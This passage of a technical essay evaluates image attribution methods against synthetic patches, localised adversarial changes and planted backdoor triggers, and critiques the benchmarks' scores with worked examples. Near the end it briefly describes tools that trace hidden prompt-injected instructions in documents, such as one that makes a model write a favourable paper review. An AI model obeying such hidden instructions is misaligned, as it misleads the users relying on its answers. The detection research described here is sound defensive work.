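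None of this tests class sensitivity, because Nishankar and colleagues explained only the predicted class of each photograph. A method that always outlined the main object could score perfectly while giving every class the same map. They also took absolute values before scoring, which makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it. On the standard vision transformer, attention rollout had the best value on their stability measure, max-sensitivity (0.090), even though it has no target class.

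## Patches generated by the network itself

In a grid of photographs, the network may still use one class's picture as evidence for another. Khakzar and colleagues therefore create inputs for which they know in advance what counts towards each class. They keep the weights of a trained network fixed and adjust small patches on a background of random noise until each patch has the effect they want, such as raising the logit of one class while leaving that of another unchanged.

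One alternative is to train a network on a designed dataset, but the network may not learn the features the designer intended. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when given only the shapes near the edge, but with only the central shapes it did no better than guessing. A test based on the design would therefore have penalised an explanation that ignored the central shapes, even though that explanation would have been accurate.

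### How the search works

Let q_a be a patch meant for class a. The logit of class b is f_b(∅) for the noise alone, f_b(q_a) with q_a on the noise, and f_b(q_a, q_b) with both q_a and q_b on it. To make q_a raise the logit of a, the search minimises a loss L_a, which is either −f_a(q_a), to make the logit as high as possible, or a cross-entropy that pulls the output towards a chosen constant. Further terms in the loss penalise changes to logits that should stay constant.

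A search that adjusts the patch's pixels directly easily gets stuck in poor solutions, so Khakzar and colleagues use a "deep image prior". A decoder network with random, untrained weights turns a random input into the patch, and the search adjusts the decoder's weights instead of the pixels. Even an untrained decoder reproduces some low-level regularities of natural images, so the patches tend to look a little like their class. The researchers also move the patch around during the search so that its effect doesn't depend on its position.

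The terms are hard to balance because a change that raises one logit usually moves others too. Khakzar and colleagues first raise the target's logit alone. They then reweight the terms during the search, using running averages of the target's probability and of the relative change in the other logit. The search stops when removing a patch that should have no effect changes the output by less than a set threshold. On average over 1,000 inputs, the remaining change was 7.1% of the output in the experiments with two patches and 6.5% in the experiment with one.

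### A null patch beside a real one

The null-feature experiment uses a patch q_a that raises class a and a patch q_n that raises class b but should do nothing for a. With two patches there are only two combinations in which q_n has to be null, beside q_a and alone, so the loss for q_n has two penalties:

L_b(q_n) + (f_a(q_a, q_n) − f_a(q_a))² + (f_a(q_n) − f_a(∅))².

The tester then asks for an explanation of class a. Khakzar and colleagues define the score as the credit on q_n divided by the total credit, so a lower score is better. More patches would make the test more realistic, but with five patches, a single null patch would need 16 penalties.

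### Two patches for two classes

In the double-feature experiment, q_a should dominate the logit of a and q_b the logit of b. The search minimises two losses together:

L_a(q_a) + (f_b(q_a, q_b) − f_b(q_b))²

L_b(q_b) + (f_a(q_a, q_b) − f_a(q_a))².

When the target switches from a to b, the credit should move from one patch to the other. If A_a(i) and A_b(i) are the credit that pixel i receives in the two maps, the score is

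Σ_(i in q_a or q_b) min(A_a(i), A_b(i)) / (Σ_(i in q_a) A_a(i) + Σ_(i in q_b) A_b(i)).

If each map puts 8 units on its own patch and 2 on the other, the smaller value on each patch is 2 and the larger is 8. The score is (2 + 2)/(8 + 8) = 0.25. The table includes this case and treats each patch as a single pixel.

| Map for a: credit on q_a, q_b | Map for b: credit on q_a, q_b | Score |
|---|---|---|
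| 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 0 |
| 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 0.25 |
| 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8 | 8, 2 | 1 |
| 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.67 |

A class-blind method scores 1, however unevenly it divides the credit. A method whose credit moves in the wrong direction, as in the fourth row, also scores 1, which makes this score stricter than a measure of similarity between maps. The method in the last row is also class-blind, since its map for b differs only in being fainter, but its score improves unless the tester rescales both maps to the same total.

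Noise also improves the score, because the formula compares the maps pixel by pixel. If both maps consist of unrelated random values between 0 and 1, the values average 1/2 and the smaller of each pair averages 1/3, so the score is about 0.67 even though neither map favours the correct patch. Sparser noise would lower the score further.

### One patch and a class without evidence

The single-feature experiment has only one patch. It raises class a and should be null for class b, so its loss is

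L_a(q_a) + (f_b(q_a) − f_b(∅))².

The map for a should highlight the patch, and the map for b should not. For each target t, Khakzar and colleagues measure how far the patch stands out from the background:

r_t = (average credit inside the patch − average credit outside) / average credit outside.

The score is the correlation between r_a and r_b over many generated inputs. A high value means that the patch tends to stand out strongly in the map for b when it does in the map for a, which suggests that the class makes no difference to the map.

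But correlation ignores the overall level of both quantities, and the level matters most here. The table shows two invented methods on four inputs.

| Method | r_a | r_b | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 1 |
| Y | 9, 10, 11, 10 | 10, 9, 10, 11 | 0 |

Method X is almost perfect but gets the worst possible score. In its maps for b, the patch is at most 8% brighter than the background. Method Y makes the patch about eleven times as bright as the background for both classes and gets a score of 0. The measure is also undefined when a map is empty outside the patch, because it then divides by zero. A score from this experiment is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the maps.

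### The scores of nine methods

Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) replaces parts of a hidden layer with noise and keeps what the network needs to predict the target. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values with DeepLIFT's backward rules. FullGrad adds up gradients and bias contributions from every layer. Lower values are better in all three columns.

| Method | Null patch | Two patches | One patch |
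|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.295 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.759 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.344 | 0.759 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.507 | 0.934 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 |

Grad-CAM is the only method with a low score in every column. It could in principle score 0.050 by behaving like Y, but the example maps show that it doesn't for at least some inputs. When Khakzar and colleagues used Grad-CAM to explain the class without evidence, its map highlighted places other than the patch.

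Taken literally as a share of the credit, FullGrad's null-patch score of 1.00 means that the null patch received all the credit and the patch that drives the logit received none. Yet FullGrad's maps for two classes were nearly identical, and a method that ignores the class should give each patch about half. The scores would make more sense as the ratio of the credit on the null patch to the credit on the real one, which is about 1 for a method that ignores the class. DeepSHAP's 1.03 also fits a ratio, although negative credit elsewhere in the map could push a share above 1 too.

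The two-patch scores around 0.5 are also hard to interpret. Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map for any class of a photograph, so one would expect a score close to 1, not 0.555. A difference in brightness between the two maps could explain the lower score. For the plain gradient, whose fine detail varies with the class, pixel-level noise could explain much of the 0.469. Khakzar and colleagues describe these methods, along with DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, as switching "slightly" between the patches, and the scores don't seem to support a stronger claim.

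They conclude that only Grad-CAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation are both class-sensitive and able to ignore null features. This overlooks Extremal Perturbation's score of 0.759 in the one-patch experiment, which is the same as Integrated Gradients and worse than the plain gradient. Earlier in the paper, they write that only Grad-CAM holds up when there is a single patch. Extremal Perturbation is class-sensitive when the image contains evidence for both classes, which is a narrower claim than their conclusion.

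### Grad-CAM++ in earlier layers

Grad-CAM++ and IBA give sharper maps when applied to a network's earlier layers than to its coarse last layer. Khakzar and colleagues tested both methods on four successive stages of a ResNet, where stage 4 is the last.

| Method and experiment | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, null patch | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
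| Grad-CAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| Grad-CAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |
| IBA, null patch | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |

With two patches on the noise, Grad-CAM++ is nearly insensitive to class everywhere except in the last stage. Khakzar and colleagues advise using Grad-CAM++ and IBA only on deep layers. This advice is sound for Grad-CAM++ but less well supported for IBA. IBA scores about as well at stage 3 as at stage 4, and in the one-patch experiment it does worst at the last stage.

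The trouble with Grad-CAM++ comes from setting negative gradients to zero before adding them up, as Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020) point out in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*. Suppose a channel in an early layer responds to edges, and the target's gradient is +3 at half of its positions and −3 at the other half. Grad-CAM averages these to 0 and gives the channel no weight, while Grad-CAM++ drops the negative half and gives it a positive weight. Much the same happens for any other target, so every edge detector ends up with a positive weight and the map shows the edges in the image.

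They tested this on VGG-16 by changing Grad-CAM to take absolute values before the summation, then comparing the maps for the most and least likely class of each photograph. The rank correlation between the maps rose from 0.03 to 0.69 at the last layer, and with the altered method it was between 0.94 and 0.99 in the earlier blocks. Because they changed only one step of the method, this is strong evidence that discarding the sign causes the loss of class sensitivity. The unaltered Grad-CAM++ had a correlation of 0.37 at the last layer and 0.65 in the first block.

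### Searches that have to find something

Extremal Perturbation nearly always finds the target's patch when the image contains two patches, but it often returns the wrong patch when the only one present belongs to another class. Both results occur because the method searches for the region of a given area that keeps the target's logit highest. A patch for the target keeps that logit much higher than any other region does. When there is no such patch, the mask must still cover the required area, so the search returns whichever region is marginally better than the rest.

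Suppose the logit of b is 2.1 when the mask keeps the patch for a and 2.0 when it keeps an equally large piece of noise. The difference is within the 6.5% that Khakzar and colleagues' search left over, so the patch counts as null for b. The mask will still cover the patch, and because Fong and colleagues push mask values towards 0 and 1, the map would look as definite as one based on real evidence.

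What replaces the hidden region also matters. Khakzar and colleagues made the patch null by comparing it with noise, whereas the standard form of Extremal Perturbation compares it with a blurred copy. A patch can have no effect on a logit when compared with noise but still have one when compared with a blurred copy, so part of the 0.759 may come from this mismatch.

IBA also searches for what the network needs, but it measures success differently. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, replace a layer's activations R with

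Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is noise with the same mean and variance as the activations and λ lies between 0 and 1 at each position. Starting with λ close to 1 everywhere, the search minimises

cross-entropy for the target + β · (information that Z retains about R),

where β sets the price of information. The map shows how many bits each region still transmits at the end.

Cross-entropy depends on the target's probability, not on its logit alone. Suppose a network has two classes, both logits are 2 on plain noise, and the patch raises the logit of class a to 8. The logit of class b hasn't changed, so the patch is null for b in Khakzar and colleagues' sense, yet the probability of b has fallen from 50% to about 0.2%. When IBA explains b, removing the patch therefore lowers the cross-entropy term in its loss. Extremal Perturbation uses only the logit of b, which removing the patch doesn't change.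 This difference may explain why IBA scored 0.295 and Extremal Perturbation 0.759.

Khakzar and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, that all removal-based methods may converge on the only predictive patch in the input, even if that patch predicts another class. They also report this in individual maps from IBA. The explanation remains a conjecture because they didn't vary the objective or the replacement to see which causes the effect.

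A user could check whether such a search found any evidence for the target class. When Schulz and colleagues explained photographs, the network usually gave the target a probability close to 1 after the search. If the probability stays low, or if Extremal Perturbation's best region raises the target's logit barely more than a random region does, the map probably shows only what remained after the search rather than evidence for the target.

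Methods that look only for sufficient evidence can also give unequal credit to equally important features. In a fourth experiment, Khakzar and colleagues made two patches for the same class, each of which alone produced the full output. Ideally, both patches would get equal credit, so here a higher correlation between their credit across inputs is better. Extremal Perturbation scored −0.680 and IBA −0.223, because keeping one patch is enough to produce the output. This fits the guarantee that Schulz and colleagues give for IBA, that a region with zero bits is unnecessary for the prediction. The network may still use such a region when no noise is added. Guided Backpropagation had the best score, 0.703, but only because it credits patches whether or not they matter to the target.

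### When a patch is only nearly null

Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework guarantees that the null patch contributes nothing, but this is only approximately true, because a change of about 7% remains. If removing the null patch changes the logit by 7% and removing the real patch takes away nearly all of it, an accurate method should give the null patch a little credit, perhaps 0.07 relative to the real one. Extremal Perturbation's 0.047 is then as good as a perfect score, and Grad-CAM's 0.135 is not far off. Scores above 0.4 are much too high to be explained this way.

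The two-patch experiment has a larger gap, because its loss requires that removing q_a leaves the logit of b unchanged while q_b is present but places no condition on q_a alone. Suppose the logit of b is 0 on plain noise, 4 with q_a alone, 10 with q_b alone and 10 with both, which satisfies the loss perfectly. The Shapley value of q_a for class b is the average of 4 and 0, which is 2, and that of q_b is the average of 10 and 6, which is 8. If class a behaves in the same way with the patches reversed, the correct Shapley values are the maps that scored 0.25 in the worked example. An accurate map can therefore score above zero, and the small difference between Grad-CAM's 0.176 and IBA's 0.191 is little evidence of which method is better.

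It is also unclear what "null" should mean for a gradient. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) calls a feature globally null if the prediction function never depends on it, locally null if the function doesn't depend on it near the input, and pointwise null if the derivative at the input is zero. Each condition implies the next. Khakzar and colleagues' patches needn't satisfy any of them, because the search compares only the finished patch and the noise it replaced. For example, suppose the logit is 1 + x(1 − x), where x = 0 is the noise and x = 1 is the patch. The logit is 1 in both states, but its derivative at x = 1 is −1.

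The plain gradient's 0.835 therefore doesn't show that the gradient was inaccurate for small changes to the patch. Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods target the same kind of null. By that standard, the score is an unfair test of the gradient as a derivative, but a fair test of how people usually read a saliency map, as showing what mattered for the prediction.

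### From noise to photographs

Bright patches on random noise don't occur in practice, but Khakzar and colleagues reply that an attribution method should identify contributions correctly for any input, whether or not it resembles the training data. This justifies counting the failures against a method, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that it works on any input. It gives much less reason to trust the successes, because Grad-CAM could do well on noise and badly on photographs without contradicting the experimental results.

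There is evidence that networks process generated images differently from natural ones. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) generated images that strongly activated single class units in the network Inception-V1, then compared the activations in each layer with those for natural images. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a generated image were about as different from those for natural images of its class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. They generated whole images with another technique, so their result may not fully apply to patches made with a deep image prior. If it does, experiments with these patches should be more informative about methods that read late layers, such as Grad-CAM, than about methods that trace contributions through every layer.

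The choice of classes also matters, because Khakzar and colleagues generated the patches for randomly chosen classes, which seldom have much in common. Even for similar classes such as boxer and bull mastiff, the search would penalise any fur or body shape that raised both logits, leaving mainly the features that distinguish the two breeds. Photographs also contain the shared features, so Grad-CAM can separate two patches well and still draw similar maps for the two most likely classes of a photograph.

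Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab provide a partial comparison by running the Pointing Game in two ways on photographs that contain several kinds of object. In the ordinary version, they made a map for each class in the picture and checked whether it pointed to that class's object. In the restricted version, they used the map for the most likely class every time. A method that ignores the class should be equally accurate in both.

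| Method | Ordinary version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 66.2% | 54.1% |
| Grad-CAM++, first block | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| FullGrad | 58.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 48.7% | 47.5% |

Grad-CAM loses the most accuracy, Guided Backpropagation loses almost none, and Grad-CAM++ becomes insensitive to the class in the first block. These results agree with the patch results, but FullGrad's fit less well. Its two-patch score of 0.931 suggests that it hardly responds to the class, yet on photographs it loses about eight points, slightly more than the plain gradient. The networks and measures differ, so this doesn't refute the patch result, but it does suggest that the methods' order on noise is only a rough guide to their order on photographs.

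Zhang and colleagues, including Khakzar, later objected that the generated patches are unlike the training data and that it remains unclear which parts of a patch contribute, and how. A tester knows that the patch as a whole raises the output for class a, but cannot tell whether a map that highlights one corner of it is right. To know how every pixel contributes, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. The network recognises a few exact colours and counts the pixels of each, so the logit of a class is the number of pixels in its colour. After the softmax, pixels of every other target colour lower that class's probability.

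With this complete ground truth, Grad-CAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation passed a modest threshold for finding the pixels that support the target, though Extremal Perturbation's masks also included many other pixels. Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background colour and failed when it was black, which is only slightly different in shade. This suggests its mediocre scores on the patches may depend partly on the baseline.

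DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but confused which counted for the target and which against. In this network, switching the target from one colour to another reverses the signs of those contributions, so a method that gets the signs wrong fails to distinguish the classes even when it highlights the right pixels. This result agrees with DeepSHAP's poor scores on the generated patches, and it is harder to attribute to unusual inputs, because Zhang and colleagues know what their network does with every colour they show it.

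## Localised adversarial changes that an explanation should find

Instead of optimising patches on noise, a tester can start from an ordinary photograph and change one region until the classifier predicts another class. The rest of the photograph stays the same, so the change in that region must have caused the flip. The tester then explains the new class and checks whether the map points to the region. If M is a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the changed image is

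x̃ = x + M ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and δ is a change that an attack builds up in many small steps towards the new class.

Three groups ran experiments of this kind between 2019 and 2022, on convolutional networks that are now old. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things. All three also inferred that an explanation should attribute the new class mostly to the region whose change flipped the prediction, which is a less safe inference than it looks.

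### One region of a photograph

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) attacked the network Inception v3. They used 112 crops of their own photographs, which could not have been in the network's training data. An algorithm divided each crop into regions by colour, and they altered the ten largest regions one at a time, each time trying to make the network classify the crop as "wolf spider". They obtained 608 adversarial examples, including one in which a change to a single blossom made the network classify a flower as a wolf spider. Since the same photograph appears with different regions attacked, an explanation method can't do well by always highlighting the main object.

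They compared the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and LIME. LIME scores superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Göpfert and colleagues took LIME's best superpixels, from the top one to the top 20, and let the other two methods mark the same number of pixels. If P is the set of marked pixels and C is the attacked region, their main measure is the Jaccard index,

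|P ∩ C| / |P ∪ C|,

which is 1 for a perfect match. A second measure is the share of all pixels on which P and C agree.

LIME had the best mean rank on the Jaccard index (1.36), followed by Guided Backpropagation (2.06) and the gradient (2.58). Göpfert and colleagues report that all three recovered a substantial part of the attacked regions and did clearly better than random. But ranks don't show how much of the attacked region a method recovered, and the second measure gives high scores even to uninformative explanations. If the attacked region covers 5% of the image, an empty explanation scores 0.95 on the second measure and a random 5% of the pixels scores about 0.9, although their Jaccard indices are only 0 and about 0.03.

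Guided Backpropagation came second although its maps hardly depend on the target class, so finding the change doesn't require class sensitivity. It probably picked up the attack's noise because that noise activates many of the network's filters. To measure class sensitivity, a tester would also have to explain the original class on the same changed photograph and compare the two explanations. None of the three experiments included that comparison.

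### Patches pasted onto photographs

In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) used adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers optimised to make a network predict a chosen class. They pasted patches of five sizes at random positions and angles onto 410 ImageNet photographs, and kept the images for which ResNet-50 switched to the patch's class. Their measure, Impact Coverage, is the Jaccard index, the ratio of overlap to union.

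They also removed the region that each method marked and counted how often the prediction changed or its confidence fell by at least half. The table gives the ranges over the five patch sizes, and its last column gives the removal results for ordinary photographs. Expected Gradients is a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Two of the study's researchers had helped develop the GSInquire method.

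| Method | Coverage of the patch | Removal had an effect, with patch | Removal had an effect, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.4–1.5% | 9–11% | 38% |
| SHAP | 2.9–3.5% | 36–44% | 44% |
| Expected Gradients | 1.8–2.6% | 35–43% | 51% |
| GSInquire | 13.9–20.0% | 65–70% | 76% |

The paper reports the removal results for patched images in two versions, one of which counts only changed predictions. This stricter version can't be higher than the other, but it nearly always is in the published figures, so the columns are probably swapped. The two versions differ by little more than one percentage point, and the ranges above cover both.

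The low coverage figures depend heavily on how much of the image each method marks. If a patch fills a quarter of the image and a method marks 1% of the image, all of it inside the patch, its coverage is only 4%. SHAP's coverage was around 3%, yet removing what it marked had an effect on about 40% of the images, so some of those small regions evidently mattered. LIME did badly on both measures, which is better evidence that it missed the patches.

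This contradicts LIME's first place in the other experiment. One possible reason is that Göpfert and colleagues attacked regions of similar colour, which resemble LIME's superpixels, while a colourful patch may span several. If LIME hides only one of these superpixels, the rest of the patch may still fool the network.

### Segments of songs and photographs

Hoedt, Praher and colleagues, in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations* (*Neural Computing and Applications*, 2022), allowed the attack to change the whole input and divided the change into segments. They then explained the new class and added to the clean input only the changes in the k segments that the explanation ranked highest. The label-flip rate is the share of inputs for which this partial change still altered the prediction.

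Their audio classifier uses a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time, to decide whether a 1.6-second excerpt of music contains singing. LIME explained its predictions by ranking rectangles of the spectrogram. The three highest-ranked rectangles flipped 32% of the excerpts from singing to no singing and 41% in the other direction. A baseline that chose the rectangles where the attack had made the largest changes needed only a fraction of the 20 rectangles to flip nearly every excerpt, while LIME needed almost all of them.

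For images, they attacked five ImageNet networks and compared 13 explanation methods. They divided each photograph into 16 equal squares or about 11 superpixels. To compare pixel-level maps with LIME, they averaged the absolute credit within each segment. The table gives the label-flip rates for the top three segments, first for superpixels and then for squares.

| Network | LIME | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
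|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 69%, 41% | 58%, 42% | 60%, 44% | 52%, 39% |
| VGG-16 | 55%, 28% | 41%, 28% | 49%, 32% | 41%, 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 45%, 18% | 27%, 15% | 36%, 18% | 27%, 16% |
| DenseNet-161 | 38%, 14% | 23%, 12% | 19%, 9% | 22%, 13% |
| Inception v3 | 41%, 15% | 27%, 15% | 28%, 13% | 28%, 15% |

LIME leads by a wide margin when the segments are superpixels, but its lead almost disappears when they are squares. Segment size may explain this. Hiding a large superpixel usually changes the score more, so LIME tends to choose large ones, which puts more of the attack back into the clean image. The other methods use averages that don't depend on size. The squares are all the same size, so LIME loses this advantage.

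There may be no three segments that would flip the prediction, so a low label-flip rate doesn't prove that an explanation picked out the wrong segments. With 16 squares, a tester could check this by trying all 560 possible sets of three. On images, the baseline that selected the segments with the largest changes, without using the classifier, did about as well as most of the explanations, so the rate depends a good deal on how much of the attack the selected segments contain.

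In a further experiment, Hoedt and colleagues kept the adversarial changes only in the one, three or five segments where they were largest, and used only inputs for which these changes were enough to flip the prediction. When a single segment had changed, LIME ranked it first in fewer than half of the audio excerpts, and every method missed it in most of the photographs they show for Inception v3. They conclude that their counterexamples disprove the claim that such methods can faithfully explain the predictions of any classifier.

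### Where the credit belongs after a flip

That conclusion assumes that if changing a region flipped the class, an explanation should credit that region. Other researchers have made the same assumption. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes patches optimised both to change the prediction and to keep Grad-CAM's map dark where the patch is. It argues that if such a patch works, Grad-CAM isn't showing the true cause, because the attack is confined to the patch. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) reports no correlation between the location of adversarial changes and the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted, and treats this as a sign that such maps are unreliable.

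The label flips because of how the changed photograph differs from the original. An ordinary explanation of the new class, however, concerns only the changed photograph, perhaps compared with a black image, and the unchanged pixels may also support that class. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that pixels outside the attacked region can contribute to both the old label and the new one.

Suppose the logits for "flower" and "wolf spider" are each the sum of two contributions, one from the attacked region and one from the rest of the photograph. The table shows three attacks that each change the prediction to "wolf spider" by altering only the region. Each pair of numbers lists the region's contribution first.

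| Photograph | Flower logit | Spider logit | Spider minus flower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0 + 4 = 4 | −5 + 1 = −4 |
| Attack adds evidence for the spider | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Attack removes evidence for the flower | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Attack creates evidence against the flower | −3 + 3 = 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

A perfectly accurate explanation of the spider's logit gives the region 60% of the credit after the first attack and none after the second or third. An explanation of the difference between the two classes' logits gives it 50%, 0% and 75% after the three attacks. Neither explanation finds the region after the second attack, because the region no longer contributes to either class. The prediction flipped because the region lost its earlier contribution, which is visible only by comparison with the original photograph.

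An audio attack that turns singing into no singing may work like the second attack. If it hides the traces of a voice in one rectangle, covering that rectangle afterwards changes the classifier's output little, so LIME is unlikely to rank the rectangle highly. The attacks in these experiments can work in any of the three ways, because the loss they minimise falls both when the new class's logit rises and when the other logits fall.

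Explaining the old class as well would not always show whether a method is class-sensitive. After the first attack, the region accounts for 60% of the spider's credit and 63% of the flower's, so accurate maps for the two classes would both highlight it.

Integrated Gradients can explain the change itself if the tester uses the original photograph as the baseline. Unchanged pixels then match the baseline, so they receive zero attribution. But this is true for any network and any target class, so a perfect localisation score would be evidence only of the choice of baseline.

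The inference is safer when the changed region alone supplies most of the new class's logit. A tester can check this by comparing that logit on the original photograph, the changed one and a blank image. Adversarial patches are a favourable case because a patch that works at many positions on many photographs must itself supply much of the evidence for the new class. The inference is weaker for small changes tailored to one photograph, particularly if the new class was already a close second.

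### Triggers planted during training

Some researchers make the evidence in the region more predictable by changing how the network is trained. They stamp a small pattern, called a trigger, on some of the training images and label those images as a chosen class. The network learns to predict that class whenever the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

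Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, planted triggers in 36 networks and tested seven explanation methods. They drew a rectangle around the area each map highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger. They also restored the original pixels inside the rectangle and counted how often the network returned to the correct class. The two measures sometimes disagreed sharply, because a rectangle that is much too large can still contain the whole trigger. For a 20 × 20 pixel trigger in the corner of the image, Grad-CAM's rectangle on ResNet-50 had an overlap score of only 0.16, yet restoring the pixels inside it always brought back the correct class. They report that only one of the seven methods could uncover a whole trigger.

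Some of Lin, Lee and Celik's networks had several triggers, each for a different class, but each test image contained only one. Putting two triggers in the same image and explaining each trigger's class in turn would have tested class sensitivity more directly.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, separately measured the two effects that the flower example mixes. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of a triggered image with the clean image's pixels, then measured how much of the new class's gain remained and how much of the old class's loss was recovered. Suppose a trigger raises the new class's logit from 4 to 10 and lowers the old class's from 8 to 3. If restoring the highest-ranked pixels brings the logits to 5 and 4, it removes 83% of the gain but recovers only 20% of the loss.

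All nine methods tested on ResNet-18 were better at lowering the new class's score than at recovering the old class. This would be expected of maps made for the new class, especially if they explain its logit, which carries no information about what the trigger took away from the old class.

Gradient methods and the relatives of Integrated Gradients located the trigger better when explaining logits than when explaining probabilities, while Grad-CAM and FullGrad tended to do better with probabilities. The gap narrowed on datasets with more classes. More visible triggers were not easier to find. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network needs less fine-tuning to learn an obvious trigger, so the trigger's influence may be no easier to trace.

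### Maps that bring back the original class

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, took a nearly opposite approach. They wanted an explanation of an adversarial example to recover the original class instead of revealing the attack. Their method, RelEx, searches for a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. For a target class c, it minimises

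−log P_c(m ⊙ x) + λ₁ Σ_i m_i − λ₂ log(1 − P_c((1 − m) ⊙ x)),

averaged over noisy copies of the image. The first term rewards a masked image that the network assigns to c, the second keeps the mask small, and the third penalises evidence for c in what the mask leaves out.

RelEx and other explanation methods were tested on adversarial versions of 4,000 ImageNet photographs. Each adversarial image was multiplied by the map a method produced for it, to see whether ResNet-50 returned to the original class. RelEx succeeded nearly every time, even under strong attacks, while the other methods did much worse after the smallest attack. In one example, an attack cut the probability of "white stork" from 0.986 to less than one in a billion, and masking the image raised it to 0.999.

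RelEx takes the class as an input, and its success at recovering the stork suggests that the search targeted "stork". If so, the result shows that the mask can make the network predict the class that the user asked for. Recovering the original class would count against a method's class sensitivity if the map had been made to explain the wrong prediction, because that map should show what supports the wrong class.

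Lim and colleagues took 400 photographs of a single class from CIFAR-10 and made RelEx maps for all ten classes. The masked images had probabilities close to 1 for the chosen class, whether the photographs were natural or adversarial. The masks must therefore differ from class to class, since the same mask can't make the network predict two classes at once. In that sense, RelEx passes a target-switch test.

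The photographs need not have contained good evidence for all ten classes. Suppose 50 pixels each add 0.1 to the difference between the logits of B and A, and another 50 each subtract 0.2. The total is −5, so with two classes the network gives A a probability of 99.3%. A mask that keeps only the first 50 pixels changes the total to +5, and the network then gives B 99.3%. The mask has removed all the contrary evidence, much as an attack might. Lim and colleagues write that RelEx can extract an explanation as long as relevant evidence exists, but almost any photograph contains some pixels that slightly favour each class.

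They also scored the maps by how well the marked pixels preserved the class and how much removing them destroyed it. On the ordinary ResNet-50, RelEx scored between 0.94 and 0.97, and no other method exceeded 0.18. This comparison favours RelEx because the first and third terms of its objective reward almost exactly those two properties.

RelEx assumes that neighbouring images should have the same class and similar maps. An adversarial attack changes the class that the network predicts for a neighbouring image, so an accurate map may have to change too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to robustness measures that largely ignore differences in the model's output. They argue that a good measure should expose weaknesses in the explanation method rather than in the network.

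### Restored images and inserted text

More recently, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) used known changes to test heatmaps for classifiers that detect AI-generated images. It replaces marked regions with the corresponding pixels of a paired source image, which avoids the unnatural gaps that deletion leaves. The result was negative, although the paper notes that several methods had beaten a random baseline in similar tests on ordinary object classification. Success at finding evidence for "dog" may therefore not predict success at finding evidence for "AI-generated".

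For language models, the changed region is inserted text. *TracLLM* (2025) examines long documents in which an attacker has hidden instructions or false information that changes the model's answer. It divides each document into 100-word passages and uses attribution methods, including Shapley values and a version of LIME, to find the passages responsible. *AttnTrace* (2025) addresses the same problem, for example when a hidden instruction in a paper leads a model to write a favourable review.

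In these documents, a passage can be sufficient to change the answer without being necessary. Suppose the wrong answer is 95% likely when one or both of two inserted passages are present, and 5% likely when neither is. Removing one passage leaves the probability at 95%, so a method that removes passages one at a time gives neither any credit. Shapley values give each passage half of the 90-point increase.

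The ground truth is also approximate. *TracLLM* counts a passage as malicious if it contains any part of the inserted instruction, so a passage with one word of it counts as much as a passage with nearly all of it. As in the image experiments, the methods explain only the output that the attacker wanted. A tester could also use them to explain the correct answer to the same question. The credit should then move from the inserted text to the passage that supports that answer.

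## Adversarial rewording of text

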